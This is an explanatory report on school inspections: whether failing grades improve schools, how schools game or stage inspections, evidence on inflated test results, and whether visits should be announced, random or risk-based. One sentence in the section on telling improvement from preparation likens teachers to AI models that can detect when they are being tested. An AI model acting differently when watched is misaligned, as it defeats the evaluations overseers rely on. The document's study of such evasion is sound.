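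Almost nothing changed afterwards. Researchers visited a random sample of schools three times between September 2015 and February 2016. Teachers were absent as often as in the comparison schools, spent no more time teaching, and were no more likely to use textbooks or check homework. Coordinators did not visit more often or change what they did on their visits. Pupils scored no better on the schools' own tests or on the researchers' independent tests, either after three to four months or after 15 to 18 months. The estimates rule out gains above 0.1 to 0.15 SD, but not a gain of 0.07 to 0.09 SD, as Hussain found in English, or one as small as the Dutch average.

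Interviews with teachers, head teachers and officials help explain the result. Many school officials treated the programme as a "data collection exercise" and did not use it to examine their own work. They made sure to submit the assessment and the plan on time, after which the programme effectively stopped.

The government expanded the programme anyway. It had planned from the start to reach about 100,000 schools, and the programme was succeeding by the measures the government could easily see, since the website showed that nearly every school had an assessment and a plan. It took separate visits and tests to find out that teaching had not changed.

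The programme grew to about 25,000 schools in the state as part of a new national scheme, Shaala Siddhi, in which schools assess themselves and outsiders verify the results. The state responded to the findings by telling schools to focus their plans on teaching and learning. Researchers evaluated this version too, without random assignment, and again found no effect on learning. Shaala Siddhi has since reached more than 600,000 schools, and the target is 1.6 million.

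No group of schools in the trial faced sanctions, so the trial alone can't show that the programme failed for lack of them. The ratings themselves may also have caused schools little embarrassment. Nine in ten schools in Madhya Pradesh were below standard, so a bad rating didn't single a school out, whereas in England about one school in 17 received a failing grade.

### Schools that stay stuck

Consequences do not always help schools recover from a run of poor grades. Muñoz-Chereau, Hutchinson and Ehren studied 580 "stuck" schools in England, which Ofsted had consistently graded below "good" between 2005 and 2018. They matched these with 580 similar schools that had not become stuck, and carried out 56 interviews and focus groups at 16 schools (Nuffield Foundation, *How to support the improvement of 'stuck' schools*, 2022).

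Research has found that a low grade can make a school harder to improve. *'Stuck' schools* (Education Policy Institute, 2022) reports that after a school's first low grade, its intake tended to become poorer and more of its teachers left. *Place-based disparities faced by stuck schools in England* (Ehren, Hutchinson and Muñoz-Chereau, 2023) describes a cycle in which schools in difficult places get worse grades, the grades drive teachers away, and losing teachers leads to more bad grades.

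The same researchers call the grade only a "modest contributing factor" in a school's failure to improve. Having good or outstanding schools nearby predicted getting stuck better than the school's own performance did, presumably because teachers and better-off families find it easier to leave when there are attractive alternatives. In *How stuck schools are overcoming isolation*, Ofsted counted 415 schools stuck for 13 years or more and conceded that the accountability system, including inspection, is partly responsible for their lack of progress.

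These findings don't contradict those of Hussain or of Allen and Burgess. The study selected the 580 schools because they had not recovered, so we can't infer from them how a typical school responds to a bad grade. Many of their low grades were also not failing grades, since "below good" includes "satisfactory", which Ofsted later renamed "requires improvement". Failing schools can also gain 0.1 SD on average even if some of them decline.

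The interviews do suggest how pressure can go wrong. The researchers thought the return visits to the case-study schools were arguably too frequent and inconsistent, and the visits sometimes raised false hopes about the next full inspection. Schools had little time to carry out one set of recommendations before the next inspectors arrived. Even so, many head teachers, teachers and governors valued Ofsted's role in helping them improve. The researchers recommend more time between visits, more stable staffing and considerably more money. Stuck schools already get slightly more funding than others, but English schools are funded largely by the pupil, and stuck schools struggle to fill their places.

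### What a bad grade does to the head teacher

Some of the consequences fall on the head teacher. *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026) followed the heads of English secondary schools that Ofsted inspected between 2006 and 2008. It compared heads whose school's grade had changed with those whose school's grade had not.

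Downgrades affected heads much more than upgrades did. In the online appendix to their paper, Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2025) estimate that a downgrade lowered a head's salary by about 2.7%, or nearly £2,000 a year at the time. An upgrade made no statistically significant difference. A lower grade for leadership made a head 7.7 percentage points more likely to leave England's state schools altogether. Within three years, 37% of downgraded schools had a new head, compared with 31% of schools whose grade had not changed. These figures cover all downgrades, including from "outstanding" to "good", so the effect of failing may well be larger. *Public sector performance disclosure* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports much smaller effects on ordinary teachers.

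Heads of schools that fail an inspection are much more likely to leave than other heads. According to Schools Week's *Ofsted chief told of ousted heads' gagging clause ordeals*, three in five school leaders had left within a year of an "inadequate" judgement (the later name for the failing grade). Some of them would have left anyway, because a school that fails is often already in trouble.

*Performance Information and Personnel Decisions in the Public Sector*, a study of Texas primary schools, avoids that problem by comparing equally effective principals whose schools fell on either side of a grade boundary. It reports that principals just above the boundary between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" were more likely to keep their jobs and earned more than those just below it. There were no such differences at the higher boundaries.

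Heads therefore have a strong personal reason to avoid a failing grade, which may be why schools respond to one. Some schools may also improve because the head is replaced. This probably explains little of the rise in primary school scores that Hussain found within eight months of inspection, which is too soon for most new heads to have had much effect. But a head can lose a career over a verdict that was partly luck, and good heads may avoid the schools most likely to fail, which need them most.

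### Was it the threat or the help?

Extra resources can't explain most of the gains in England. In the period Hussain studied, 4.5% of schools got a notice to improve and 1.5% went into special measures. Special measures, which could bring more resources as well as new leaders and governors, therefore applied to only a quarter of failing schools. To account for the whole average gain of 0.12 SD in mathematics, those schools would have had to gain 0.48 SD, which is implausibly large. The borderline secondary schools also improved without new money from the government, although Allen and Burgess could not tell whether the schools changed how they spent their existing money.

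However, pressure may work only on schools that can respond to it. When a school got only a notice to improve, inspectors believed its leaders could turn it around. Allen and Burgess warn that their results are unlikely to apply to schools that fail badly. They add that failing many more schools might not help either, because a much higher pass mark could discourage schools that now just fail. The stuck schools also seem to have had trouble responding, with high staff turnover and too little time between visits to act on what inspectors had told them.

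The trial in Madhya Pradesh doesn't settle whether consequences matter, because schools there got neither sanctions nor much help. Coordinators were meant to support the schools, but J-PAL reports no sustained improvement in the support they gave. The trial does show that an accurate assessment and a written plan are not enough on their own.

The Tanzanian experiment by Cilliers and Habyarimana is better evidence on the effect of help. Text messages to local officers raised scores where the officers were well equipped, even though the messages added no new penalty for schools. This suggests that follow-up by someone with the means to visit and press for changes can work without a formal sanction.

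Cost is a reason to try pressure first where a school's leaders are capable. Allen and Burgess note that a notice to improve costs almost nothing once an inspectorate exists, though England's inspection system cost £207 million, or 0.27% of the schools budget. They contrast it with the early academies, struggling schools that the government relaunched with new managers and a lot of new money. Exam results at those schools rose by as much as 0.18 standard deviations. Allen and Burgess would therefore give a borderline failing school a few years to improve on its own before trying anything so expensive.

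## Do schools improve, or only prepare for the inspector?

Schools usually do some of each. Head teachers who feel more pressure from inspectors report doing more to improve their schools, but they are also much more likely to say that inspection has narrowed what their schools teach. Some schools deceive inspectors, but nobody knows how many because most of the evidence comes from the schools themselves.

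Hussain checked whether gaming explained the gains in mathematics and English tests at failing English primary schools, and the gains looked mostly genuine. But inspectors also judge lessons, behaviour, leadership and documents, which those checks did not cover. A school can make each of these look better for a two-day inspection without changing it for the rest of the year.

### Deception, narrowing and strain

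De Wolf and Janssens sorted the unwanted effects of inspection by whether anyone intended them in a 2007 review. Ehren, Jones and Perryman later did the same with the findings of 49 studies, most of them English, in *Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*.

**Deliberate deception** means a school knowingly makes itself look better than it is. A teacher may put on a special lesson for the inspector, a head may write policies that nobody will follow, or the school may send its most disruptive pupils on a trip for the week. These are examples of window dressing, which is gaming aimed at the visit. A school can also doctor its records. *The unintended consequences of school inspection*, by Jones, Tymms and colleagues, reports that some Dutch schools listed outdoor playtime as lessons in their timetables to reach the legal minimum of teaching hours.

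**Unintended narrowing** happens when teachers concentrate on what inspectors look at and neglect the rest. If inspectors focus on mathematics and reading, other subjects lose time. If the official standards do not reward a new teaching method, nobody tries it. This involves no dishonesty. The staff may sincerely believe they are improving the school, and they may be partly right, but whatever the standards leave out suffers.

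**Stress and extra work** are side effects that can hurt staff even when the school doesn't change its teaching. English studies describe intense anxiety before visits and teachers going off sick afterwards, particularly in schools under special measures. Some teachers found the visit itself less traumatic than they had expected.

Where inspection grades rely on exam results, schools also have a reason to teach to the test. This can be good if a school responds by teaching more or teaching better, but it may instead drill pupils on old questions, give them the answers or keep weak pupils out of the exam. Some responses are harder to judge. Spending an hour explaining how a multiple-choice paper works may help pupils show what they know, but ten hours on the examiners' favourite type of question will raise marks without pupils learning much of the subject.

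In *Incentives in K-12 Education*, the economist Burton Weisbrod (2025) argues that large rewards for test scores invite schools to respond as members of Congress would if they were paid for each bill they passed. Critics called the US Congress of 2013–14 the least productive in history because it passed so few bills, but nobody proposed paying its members by the bill. They would have split each law into many small ones.

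### Playing the game at Northgate

Jane Perryman's study of Northgate, a pseudonym for an English secondary school, gives the most detailed account of window dressing. The school had recently come out of special measures and was due another inspection. Under the 2003 rules, it got eight weeks' notice.

Northgate used the time to prepare a performance. It gave teachers a training day to work on their lesson plans, which all had to follow the same format. The inspectors had asked for the work of six pupils in each year group, including two low achievers, so departments looked for low achievers whose books "aren't too low". Staff rehearsed their meetings with inspectors and even the ordinary morning briefing, which went as planned in front of 13 inspectors. About 20 of the most troublesome pupils spent the week at an outdoor centre or on day trips.

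The school also had to write an evaluation of itself. A governor who had worked with Ofsted advised the senior staff to write it strategically, naming the school's strengths without overplaying them and mentioning weaknesses only alongside plans to fix them. This was sensible advice for a school that feared a bad grade, but a school that hides a serious problem is unlikely to get help with it, so inspection fails to improve the school through feedback.

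One middle manager, who had lost respect for the whole process, told Perryman a year later that "it is too easy to fool Ofsted". Northgate is only one school, so the case shows how far a school can go to prepare for inspectors but not how common this is. English schools also now get about a day's notice, which leaves much less time for rehearsal.

### How common is it?

Estimates vary widely because researchers have asked different people about different things. In a 1999 study, 81% of the English heads surveyed said that inspectors had not seen their school in its normal state. In an earlier survey, a third of teachers said that the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. These figures don't measure deception, because a teacher who prepares unusually well or picks a safe topic also gives an untypical lesson. Ofsted said in 2012 that it had heard of only "a handful" of possible misrepresentations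 in more than 5,500 inspections the year before, but that count includes only the cases somebody reported to it.

The best comparative figures come from Jones and colleagues, who used a seven-country survey of head teachers that began in 2011. 1,122 heads answered all five questions about side effects. The table shows the percentage of heads in each country who agreed with each of four statements, with countries listed roughly from the highest-pressure inspection system to the lowest.

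| Country (approximate number of heads) | Inspection has narrowed our curriculum and teaching | I discourage new methods that don't fit the inspectors' criteria | Our latest documents and data make us look better than we are | Preparation is mainly paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (235) | 40 | 9 | 10 | 46 |
| Netherlands (46) | 51 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Sweden (350) | 9 | 12 | 2 | 79 |
| Ireland (120) | 12 | 4 | 14 | 37 |
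| Czech Republic (43) | 19 | 7 | 2 | 84 |
| Switzerland (60) | 5 | 34 | 8 | 70 |
| Austria, Styria only (300) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 46 |
| All heads | 15 | 10 | 7 | 58 |

The 15% average in the bottom row is a poor guide to England or the Netherlands, because more than half of the answers came from Sweden and Austria, where few heads reported narrowing. The Dutch figures are also shaky. With 46 heads, the true share reporting narrowing could easily be anywhere from 37% to 65%, and the researchers deliberately sought out Dutch schools at risk of failing.

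Only about 14% of the English schools that received the survey took part. Their exam results and inspection grades were similar to those of the other schools, but their headteachers may have been more or less candid.

Self-reports are a particularly poor guide to gaming, because heads who have misled the inspectorate have good reason not to admit it. This suggests that the 7% figure is too low. Reports of narrowing could instead be too high, because heads who dislike inspection may blame it for narrowing it didn't cause.

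Jones and colleagues tried to check whether heads were being honest. They asked teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their head discouraged new methods, and compared the answers with the head's own. In 80% of cases the two were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence of honesty, because most heads' answers were bunched at the low end of the scale. If teachers' answers had the same spread as the heads' but were otherwise unrelated to them, roughly three-quarters would still have fallen within a point. The check also covered only new teaching methods, so it doesn't show whether heads were honest about the data they sent to inspectors. Nobody asked heads about staged lessons or hidden pupils.

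Researchers can look for cheating directly instead of relying on self-reports. In the Netherlands, Ehren and Swanborn found that teachers in more than 5% of schools broke the rules while giving tests, for instance by prompting pupils with the right answer, even though inspectors were watching. Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's test records for suspicious patterns and found signs that teachers had altered answers in 4% to 5% of classes. Both figures are probably too low, because these methods miss anyone who cheats carefully.

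Ehren and Swanborn also found that about 30% of Dutch schools had let pupils they expected to do badly skip tests that counted towards the school's record. But strong and weak schools behaved much alike, so avoiding a bad inspection may not have been the reason.

### Does pressure bring more improvement as well as more side effects?

*Does accountability pressure through school inspections promote school improvement?* (Altrichter and Kemethofer, 2015) used the same seven-country survey to compare heads who felt pressure to do well in inspections with heads who did not. Heads who felt pressure reported more improvement work of every kind the researchers asked about, including self-evaluation and cooperation between teachers. The differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 standard deviations of the heads' answers. These heads also reported more narrowing, and that difference was much larger, at 1.07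 standard deviations.

The same pattern appears between countries. Nearly all English heads said they felt pressure, compared with fewer than a third in Austria, and the English heads reported more improvement work and more narrowing. Ehren and colleagues also linked narrowing and less experimentation to inspectors' extra visits to weak schools. These results all come from one project's survey of heads, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

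The side effects reported here are more believable than the improvement, because head teachers under pressure may feel more need to report improvement, as Altrichter and Kemethofer warn. But English schools also face published league tables of exam results, which could narrow the curriculum even without inspections.

Pressure seems to make schools study the inspection criteria more than it makes them listen to inspectors. In the survey, heads who felt pressure paid more attention to the inspectorate's standards but were no more willing to accept inspectors' feedback. English heads were less willing to accept it than Swedish or Austrian heads.

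Reducing the pressure would not remove every side effect. Swiss heads felt little pressure but were the most likely to discourage new methods, and Czech and Swedish heads complained most about paperwork. Jones and colleagues think the Czech complaints reflect the purpose of inspection there, which is mainly to check that schools obey the law.

### Is a person harder to fool than a test?

An inspector can ask a follow-up question, open a different exercise book or hear something from a member of staff. An anonymous science teacher wrote on a Tes forum about helping out at a struggling London school, whose managers introduced the teacher to inspectors as the acting head of science. The teacher told the inspectors the truth, and the school went into special measures. But inspectors can also be biased or easily impressed, and those at Northgate sat through a rehearsed briefing.

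The best experiment on this question concerns teachers' pay. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, worked with about 230 private schools in Pakistan that belonged to one large chain. They randomly assigned each school to one of three ways of setting pay rises for a year:

- Every teacher got 5%.
- Teachers got between 0% and 10%, depending on how their manager, usually the principal or vice-principal, ranked them against colleagues.
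- Teachers got between 0% and 10%, depending on how much progress their pupils made in tests compared with pupils who had started at the same level.

Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by about 0.09 SD compared with the flat pay rise. The gains also appeared on questions from international tests and the previous year's syllabus, for which teachers had no reason to prepare students. So even the teachers whose pay depended on test scores produced some real learning.

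But they produced it differently. In 6,800 hours of filmed lessons, test preparation took up 0.14 minutes of a 20-minute observation under flat pay and 0.76 minutes under test-based pay, a fivefold rise but still under 4% of the time. Teachers on test-based pay also yelled at pupils more. Their pupils reported less love of learning than pupils whose teachers answered to a manager, and were more likely to want to change schools. On a broader index of pupils' social and emotional development, the two groups differed by only 0.05 SD, with borderline statistical significance.

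Unlike inspectors, the managers worked in the school all year, spent about a third of their time overseeing staff and watched each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year. A teacher can stage one lesson for a stranger much more easily than a year of lessons for the principal. The quality of the manager also mattered, since Andrabi and Brown detected no benefit under the worst fifth of managers.

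Human judgement also loses some of its advantage when the judge relies on test scores. Before the experiment, managers had set goals for each teacher. Where those goals stressed test results and the manager's rating then decided pay, pupils' scores rose but their social and emotional development suffered. An inspectorate that bases its grades largely on exam results could have a similar effect.

Test results vary just as much depending on who runs the test. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tests nearly seven million pupils a year, and their own teachers supervise and mark the papers. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) checked the January 2017 results by retesting pupils in 283 schools a month later on some of the same multiple-choice questions, with outsiders supervising and marking.

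In the retest, pupils answered 25% of the mathematics questions correctly, but their official score on the same questions was 64%. In Hindi, the figures were 38% and 72%. Weak pupils' official scores were the most inflated.

In middle-school classes where the state used several versions of the paper and had outsiders mark it, the gap between the two sets of scores was smaller than in other classes in the same schools. It was half as large in mathematics and a quarter as large in Hindi. Pupils might have forgotten some answers within a month, or tried less hard the second time, but forgetting can't explain why the gap differed between classes. Researchers who watched some of the official tests also saw pupils copying and teachers helping them.

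Nobody's pay, promotion or progress to the next grade depended on these tests, although teachers may have feared awkward questions about poor results. Schools can therefore inflate their results even when the formal stakes are low. The official scores still ranked schools in roughly the right order, so officials could have used them to find the weakest schools but not to measure how much pupils knew.

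Better test security can fix much of this. *Improving administrative data at scale*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes an experiment Singh ran in about 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. Pupils who took the official test on paper scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher than they did in an independent retest, while pupils who took it on tablets scored about the same in both.

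### Telling improvement from preparation

If a school has really improved, the gain should last after the inspector leaves. About half of the gain that Hussain found did. But a gain can also last because the school fakes it again every year. In Madhya Pradesh, average official scores rose from 57 to 69 out of 100 between 2012/13 and 2016/17, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21% to 3%. Over roughly the same period, an independent survey found that the share of third-graders in the state's government schools who could read a second-grade text rose only from 7% to 10%. A lasting gain is therefore convincing evidence of improvement only if the school does not control the later measurement.

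Improvement should also show up on measures that the inspector does not use. The unfamiliar questions in Pakistan and the retests in India were both such measures, and they produced opposite results. The extra measure has to test what the school claims to have improved, because better mathematics teaching need not make pupils better at history. Measures of other things are still useful because they can reveal what was lost in achieving the improvement. Without the pupil survey in Pakistan, the two kinds of performance pay would have looked equally good.

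It is hardest to establish whether a change holds on ordinary days, because teachers may teach differently when observed. People who test AI models have a similar problem when a model can detect that it is being tested. In a seminar at the Center for the Advanced Study of India, Singh explained how the evaluation of Madhya Pradesh's inspection programme addressed this problem in schools. Teachers knew when researchers were watching a lesson. The researchers therefore also checked a random sample of pupils' homework books to see whether anyone had ever corrected them, since teachers can't easily mark months of homework overnight. They found that the programme had not made teachers check more homework.

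Preparing for inspection sometimes becomes a school's ordinary routine. While Northgate was in special measures, its teachers behaved as though inspectors were always there, to train themselves and their pupils for the next visit. Whether this improved ordinary school days depends on whether the lessons inspectors wanted to see were also the ones from which pupils learned most, and we can't tell that from Perryman's interviews.

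## Should visits be regular, announced or random?

Surprise visits are better at stopping a school from neglecting something it could quickly fix, while regular visits are better for keeping track of how every school is doing. An inspectorate that wants both benefits can leave a school alone for a while after each visit and then visit again at a random time.

There is more theory than evidence on how to schedule visits. In Washington, D.C., pupils did worse in tests when their teachers knew that no observer could turn up. But there is little direct evidence on whether pupils learn more when an inspectorate stops announcing its visits.

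### A worked example

Suppose an organisation saves £1,000 for each week it neglects some duty, such as keeping its safety records up to date. If an inspector finds the neglect, the organisation pays a £100,000 fine. It needs four weeks to put everything right, and afterwards nobody can tell that anything was wrong. Call the weekly saving s, the fine F and the repair time w.

If the inspector comes every 52 weeks on a known date, the organisation can neglect the duty for 48 weeks, spend four weeks catching up, and pass. At £1,000 for each week of neglect, it saves £48,000 a year. Raising the fine to £10 million would not change this, because the organisation can always avoid the fine.

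Now suppose the inspector comes just as often on average but chooses the weeks by lottery, with a 1-in-52 chance of a visit each week. A week of neglect still saves £1,000, but it now costs an average of £100,000/52, or about £1,923, in fines. In general, neglect doesn't pay if:

F/52 > s, or F > 52s

Here that means any fine above £52,000. The organisation then behaves all year, although the inspector makes no more visits than before.

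Rarer visits need larger penalties. With one random visit every four years on average, the weekly chance of a visit is 1 in 208 and the fine has to exceed £208,000. A government can't keep raising the penalty indefinitely, because few people would accept a ruinous one for a single bad verdict that might be wrong.

Advance notice can undo the effect of choosing visits at random. If an organisation gets four weeks' warning, it can neglect its duties until the warning arrives and then fix the problems before the visit. The notice period therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to fix a problem, which varies a lot. A school can fill in missing paperwork overnight and rehearse lessons in a few weeks, but it can't teach a year of mathematics in that time. Surprise therefore matters most for things a school can fix or hide quickly.

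A pure lottery would also leave some organisations unvisited for a year or more. If each had a 1-in-52 chance of a visit every week, about 36% would get no visit in a given year, and 13% would get none in two years. That is a serious drawback if parents or ministers want a recent report on every school.

### When a known date works as well or better

The example assumes that catching up removes all trace of the neglect. If neglect instead leaves permanent evidence that the inspector always finds, an organisation that neglects its duty for the whole year before a known visit saves 52s and pays F, so it behaves if F is greater than 52s. This is the same condition as under the lottery, so surprise adds no deterrence. An inspector who checks months of marked homework can therefore safely give more warning than one who only watches lessons.

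The best timing also depends on what neglect leads to. Suppose people lose their jobs if they fail an inspection. If a guard at a nuclear plant stops paying attention, an accident may end the job long before a distant inspection, so the guard has little reason to fear that inspection. Random visits work better because one could always come tomorrow. For a researcher working towards a discovery, scheduled reviews deter laziness at little cost. A lazy researcher will probably still be at work when the review comes round, whereas a diligent one may have finished by then, making the review unnecessary.

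Inspectors may also have too few resources to deter neglect everywhere. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests with speed traps. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is £100. If they keep the locations secret, a driver who speeds for a mile faces an average fine of £10. That deters drivers who gain £5 from speeding for a mile, so the whole road is safe. But if drivers gain £20, they will speed everywhere. The police then do better to announce where they are, which makes those 10 miles safe.

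In Lazear's analysis, it is better to tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what a test covers, because otherwise they may not study any of the material. An inspectorate that can visit only occasionally has a similar reason to publish what it checks, although schools may then neglect whatever it leaves out.

All this assumes that inspectors only want to change behaviour. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) also considered a regulator that wants information. In their model, a firm profits from a reputation for quality. Its quality is either high or low and changes from time to time, partly by chance and partly with the firm's effort. The public learns the true quality only when the regulator inspects.

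If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, its cheapest policy is to keep the chance of a visit constant at every moment, as in the lottery. If the chance varied, it would sometimes be too low to keep the firm working or higher than necessary.

If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Suppose a good school has a 10% chance of slipping each year. A month after a good report, the chance that it has slipped is less than 1%, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from another visit. After four years the chance is about 34%, and they would learn much more. Choosing schools at random would waste some visits on schools that inspectors had just seen.

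A regulator that wants both should give each firm a "holiday" from inspection after a visit. When the holiday ends, the regulator should inspect some firms at once and put the rest into a pool, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each has waited. Firms still have a reason to make an effort during the holiday because quality changes slowly, so any damage may still be there when the inspectors return. This schedule therefore suits things like a school's curriculum better than things a school can let slip and restore within weeks. The model also assumes that inspectors always see the true quality and that firms care about their reputation rather than fines.

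Regular visits have another advantage where the regulator relies on firms to report their own breaches. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, found that the regulator can then maximize compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while a firm is admitting to a problem. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for the regulator to neglect its inspections, because anyone can see when it has missed one. It is much harder to tell whether a regulator is honestly choosing visits at random.

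### England's shrinking notice period

English schools once had more than a year to prepare for an inspection. The table draws on Stewart's *Ofsted plans 'dawn raids' for all* for the period up to early 2012 and on Ofsted's announcements after that.

| Period | Notice before an inspection |
|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | More than 52 weeks |
| 2000–05 | 6 to 8 weeks |
| 2005–09 | 2 to 5 days |
| 2009–12 | 0 to 2 days |
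| From September 2012 | A call the afternoon before |
| Now | A call on Monday morning, usually for a visit starting on Tuesday |

The 2005 cut in notice probably mattered most, because it ruled out the weeks of rehearsal that Perryman saw at Northgate. The later argument was about the remaining day or two of notice.

In January 2012 Michael Wilshaw, Ofsted's new chief inspector, announced that schools would get no notice of inspections from September. Four days earlier, Tes had published teachers' stories of schools that paid unruly pupils to truant and passed around ready-made artwork when inspectors were due. Ofsted had received 38 complaints in eight months about schools' conduct during inspections. It had already made about 1,500 surprise visits in the previous 18 months to schools it was worried about.

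Head teachers objected strongly. Russell Hobby, who led the heads' union NAHT, argued that if a school could hide widespread failure in two days, "the whole concept of inspection is flawed". Widespread failure does usually take much longer than two days to repair or conceal, but his argument doesn't cover smaller deceptions that a school can arrange with a phone call, such as sending a few pupils away for the day.

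Notice also gives parents time to tell inspectors what they think. Ofsted dropped a plan for no-notice inspections in 2009 after parents complained that they would lose this chance. By 2012 parents could comment on a website all year, though headteachers doubted that the comments would be reliable or representative.

Wilshaw gave up the plan for no-notice inspections within months. Ofsted's *Changes to education inspections announced* (2012) explains that calling schools the afternoon before an inspection would let heads make practical arrangements and tell parents and governors. Ofsted kept the right to inspect without notice and promised to keep the notice period under review, because parents had strongly supported surprise visits. Ofsted later revived the plan for all schools and then scrapped it again, according to Tes' *Ofsted announces another U-turn over no-notice inspections* (2014).

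We can learn little from these changes about whether shorter notice helps. Ofsted introduced them for all schools at once, so researchers have no comparison group. In September 2012 it also made outstanding teaching a condition of the top grade. Any change in grades that year could have come from the new standards.

The four-year cycle still gives English schools a rough idea of when inspectors will come. Ofsted also makes no visits in the first five school days of the autumn term. Tes reports that Ofsted moved its routine calls to Mondays to reduce the stress of waiting. A school that has heard nothing by Monday afternoon now knows it won't have a routine inspection that week. This loss of surprise matters very little, because not much neglect can build up in four days.

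Norgren reports that Sweden's school inspectorate used to give schools roughly three weeks' notice and ask for documents in advance, but now has a directive to visit unannounced. The inspections in Norgren's study took place under the old rules, so the study can't show whether unannounced visits work better.

A similar debate has begun about AI developers, though lawmakers have so far favoured yearly audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to select documents or influence its staff. It lists unannounced spot checks as one alternative and notes that they are standard practice in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene.

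### What people do when nobody can come

The best evidence on surprise visits concerns individual teachers. In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a programme in which observers watched each teacher's lessons five times a year, mostly without warning. The best teachers received bonuses of $5,000 to $25,000, and those with the lowest overall rating lost their jobs immediately.

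Phipps (2024), in *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?*, used a gap in the schedule of surprise visits. School leaders had to make one visit between December and mid-March, and an outside observer had to make another after the start of February. A teacher who got both visits early could not be visited again until the next round began in mid-March. Depending on the year, some teachers had up to six weeks before the annual tests when they knew no one would visit. About a quarter of teachers had such a gap, which lasted about six school days on average.

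The study covered three years, with about 4,000 fourth- and fifth-graders and 220 teachers each year. Phipps controlled for pupils' earlier scores and each teacher's usual results. Each day without a possible visit lowered scores by about 0.01 SD in both reading and mathematics, so the average gap lowered them by about 0.05 SD. Disruptions and suspensions also increased, which Phipps attributes to poorer preparation and classroom management.

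The main risk in this comparison is that observers visited weak teachers first, which would have given those teachers both the longest gaps and the worst results. But gap length was unrelated to teachers' experience, their previous ratings or their pupils' earlier scores. Phipps also looked at gaps after the tests, which can't have affected the scores, and found an effect close to zero.

The daily effect can't hold for the whole year, because over 180 school days it would add up to an implausible 1.8 SD. Phipps warns that the gaps fell in the weeks just before the tests, when teaching affects scores unusually directly, and that some of the loss may be temporary.

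The study is still valuable because it isolates the effect of expecting a visit, which comparing inspected schools with schools awaiting inspection can't do. The teachers all worked under the same programme and differed only in whether another observer could come before the tests. The study also shows a weakness of surprise visits within fixed periods, since a teacher who has had the visit can relax until the next period starts. However, Phipps compared possible surprise visits only with no visits, so announced visits might also have helped. Schools may respond less than these teachers, who were observed five times a year and could lose their jobs.

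An evaluator's identity can also be a surprise. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022) describes an experiment by de Janvry, He and colleagues with 3,700 junior officials in two Chinese provinces. The officials were recent graduates on two-year contracts who hoped for permanent posts. Each had two bosses, the local Communist Party leader and the head of the local administration, and the researchers randomly chose one of them to write the evaluation that counted. They told some officials at the start of the year which boss it was, and told the others only at the end. The bosses themselves did not know until the end.

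When officials knew which of their two bosses would evaluate them, that boss rated them 0.22 points higher than the other did on a seven-point scale. When they didn't know, the gap was only 0.02 points. Since the evaluator was chosen at random, this suggests that officials who knew their evaluator had worked on pleasing that boss.

The uncertainty also seems to have improved their work. Colleagues gave these officials an average score of 5.34, compared with 5.12 for those who knew. These officials also earned 2.4% more a month, including extra pay for overtime and night shifts. The gains are modest and colleagues' scores are subjective, but the pay records are consistent with them.

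School inspectors are usually strangers who stay for two days, so a school has little time to win them over. The Chinese result is more relevant when the same inspector visits repeatedly, as with a failing school.

### Choosing schools by warning signs

Inspectorates also have to decide how often to visit each school. Visits to good schools take time that inspectors could spend on bad ones, which is the main argument for risk-based inspection. The Netherlands introduced it in 2008, and *Risk-based school inspections* (Ehren and Shackleton, 2016) describes how it worked in secondary schools.

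Each year the inspectorate screened every school. It looked mainly at three years of exam results, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, and also at staff turnover, pupil numbers, finances, complaints and press reports. It then sorted schools into three groups:

- **Green** schools showed no warning signs and got no visit.
- **Orange** schools had to send in more results and documents. If these raised concerns, officials interviewed the school's board, and they visited only if the interview didn't reassure them.
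- **Red** schools went through the same checks and always got a full visit.

A school that failed the visit had to agree an improvement plan with the inspectorate. If it hadn't improved within two years, it faced stricter supervision and eventually sanctions from the education minister.

Exam results are a late warning because teaching has to get worse before results fall, and a three-year average falls more slowly still. Critics cited by Ehren and Shackleton complain that the screening finds "yesterday's problems". The screening also weakens deterrence, because a school with good results can be fairly sure that nobody will come and so has less reason to look after anything the screening doesn't cover.

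Ehren and Shackleton compared 24 schools that inspectors had classed as weak or very weak with schools in the basic category, which had passed the screening. In one of the two academic tracks they studied, weak schools' average grade in the national Dutch exam rose from 5.90 to 6.24 out of 10 in a year, while other schools' average rose from 6.02 to 6.15. A year later the two groups were about level. In the other track, weak schools' grades in the Dutch exams they set themselves fell relative to those of other schools. The study found no difference between the groups in mathematics, geography, chemistry, biology or economics.

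This is weak evidence that the targeted visits helped. The researchers made around 30 comparisons across several subjects, two tracks and two kinds of exam, so we would expect one or two significant results by chance. The inspectorate had also picked these schools largely for their poor results, so some rebound was likely anyway. Weak schools' enrolment fell by about 110 pupils relative to other schools over the period, perhaps because parents avoided them.

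Ehren and Shackleton doubt that risk-based inspection is the best approach, partly because schools that inspectors no longer visited got no feedback, and some came to think that having no warning signs meant they were good. The inspectorate responded by paying more attention to these schools and giving them all regular feedback, which took more visits and gave up some of the savings.

Sweden narrowed its inspections in a similar way. Norgren reports that the inspectorate covered every school between 2009 and 2014, then concentrated on those with the greatest needs, and from 2018 targeted only the most problematic 5%. The other 95% had little reason to expect a visit, announced or not.

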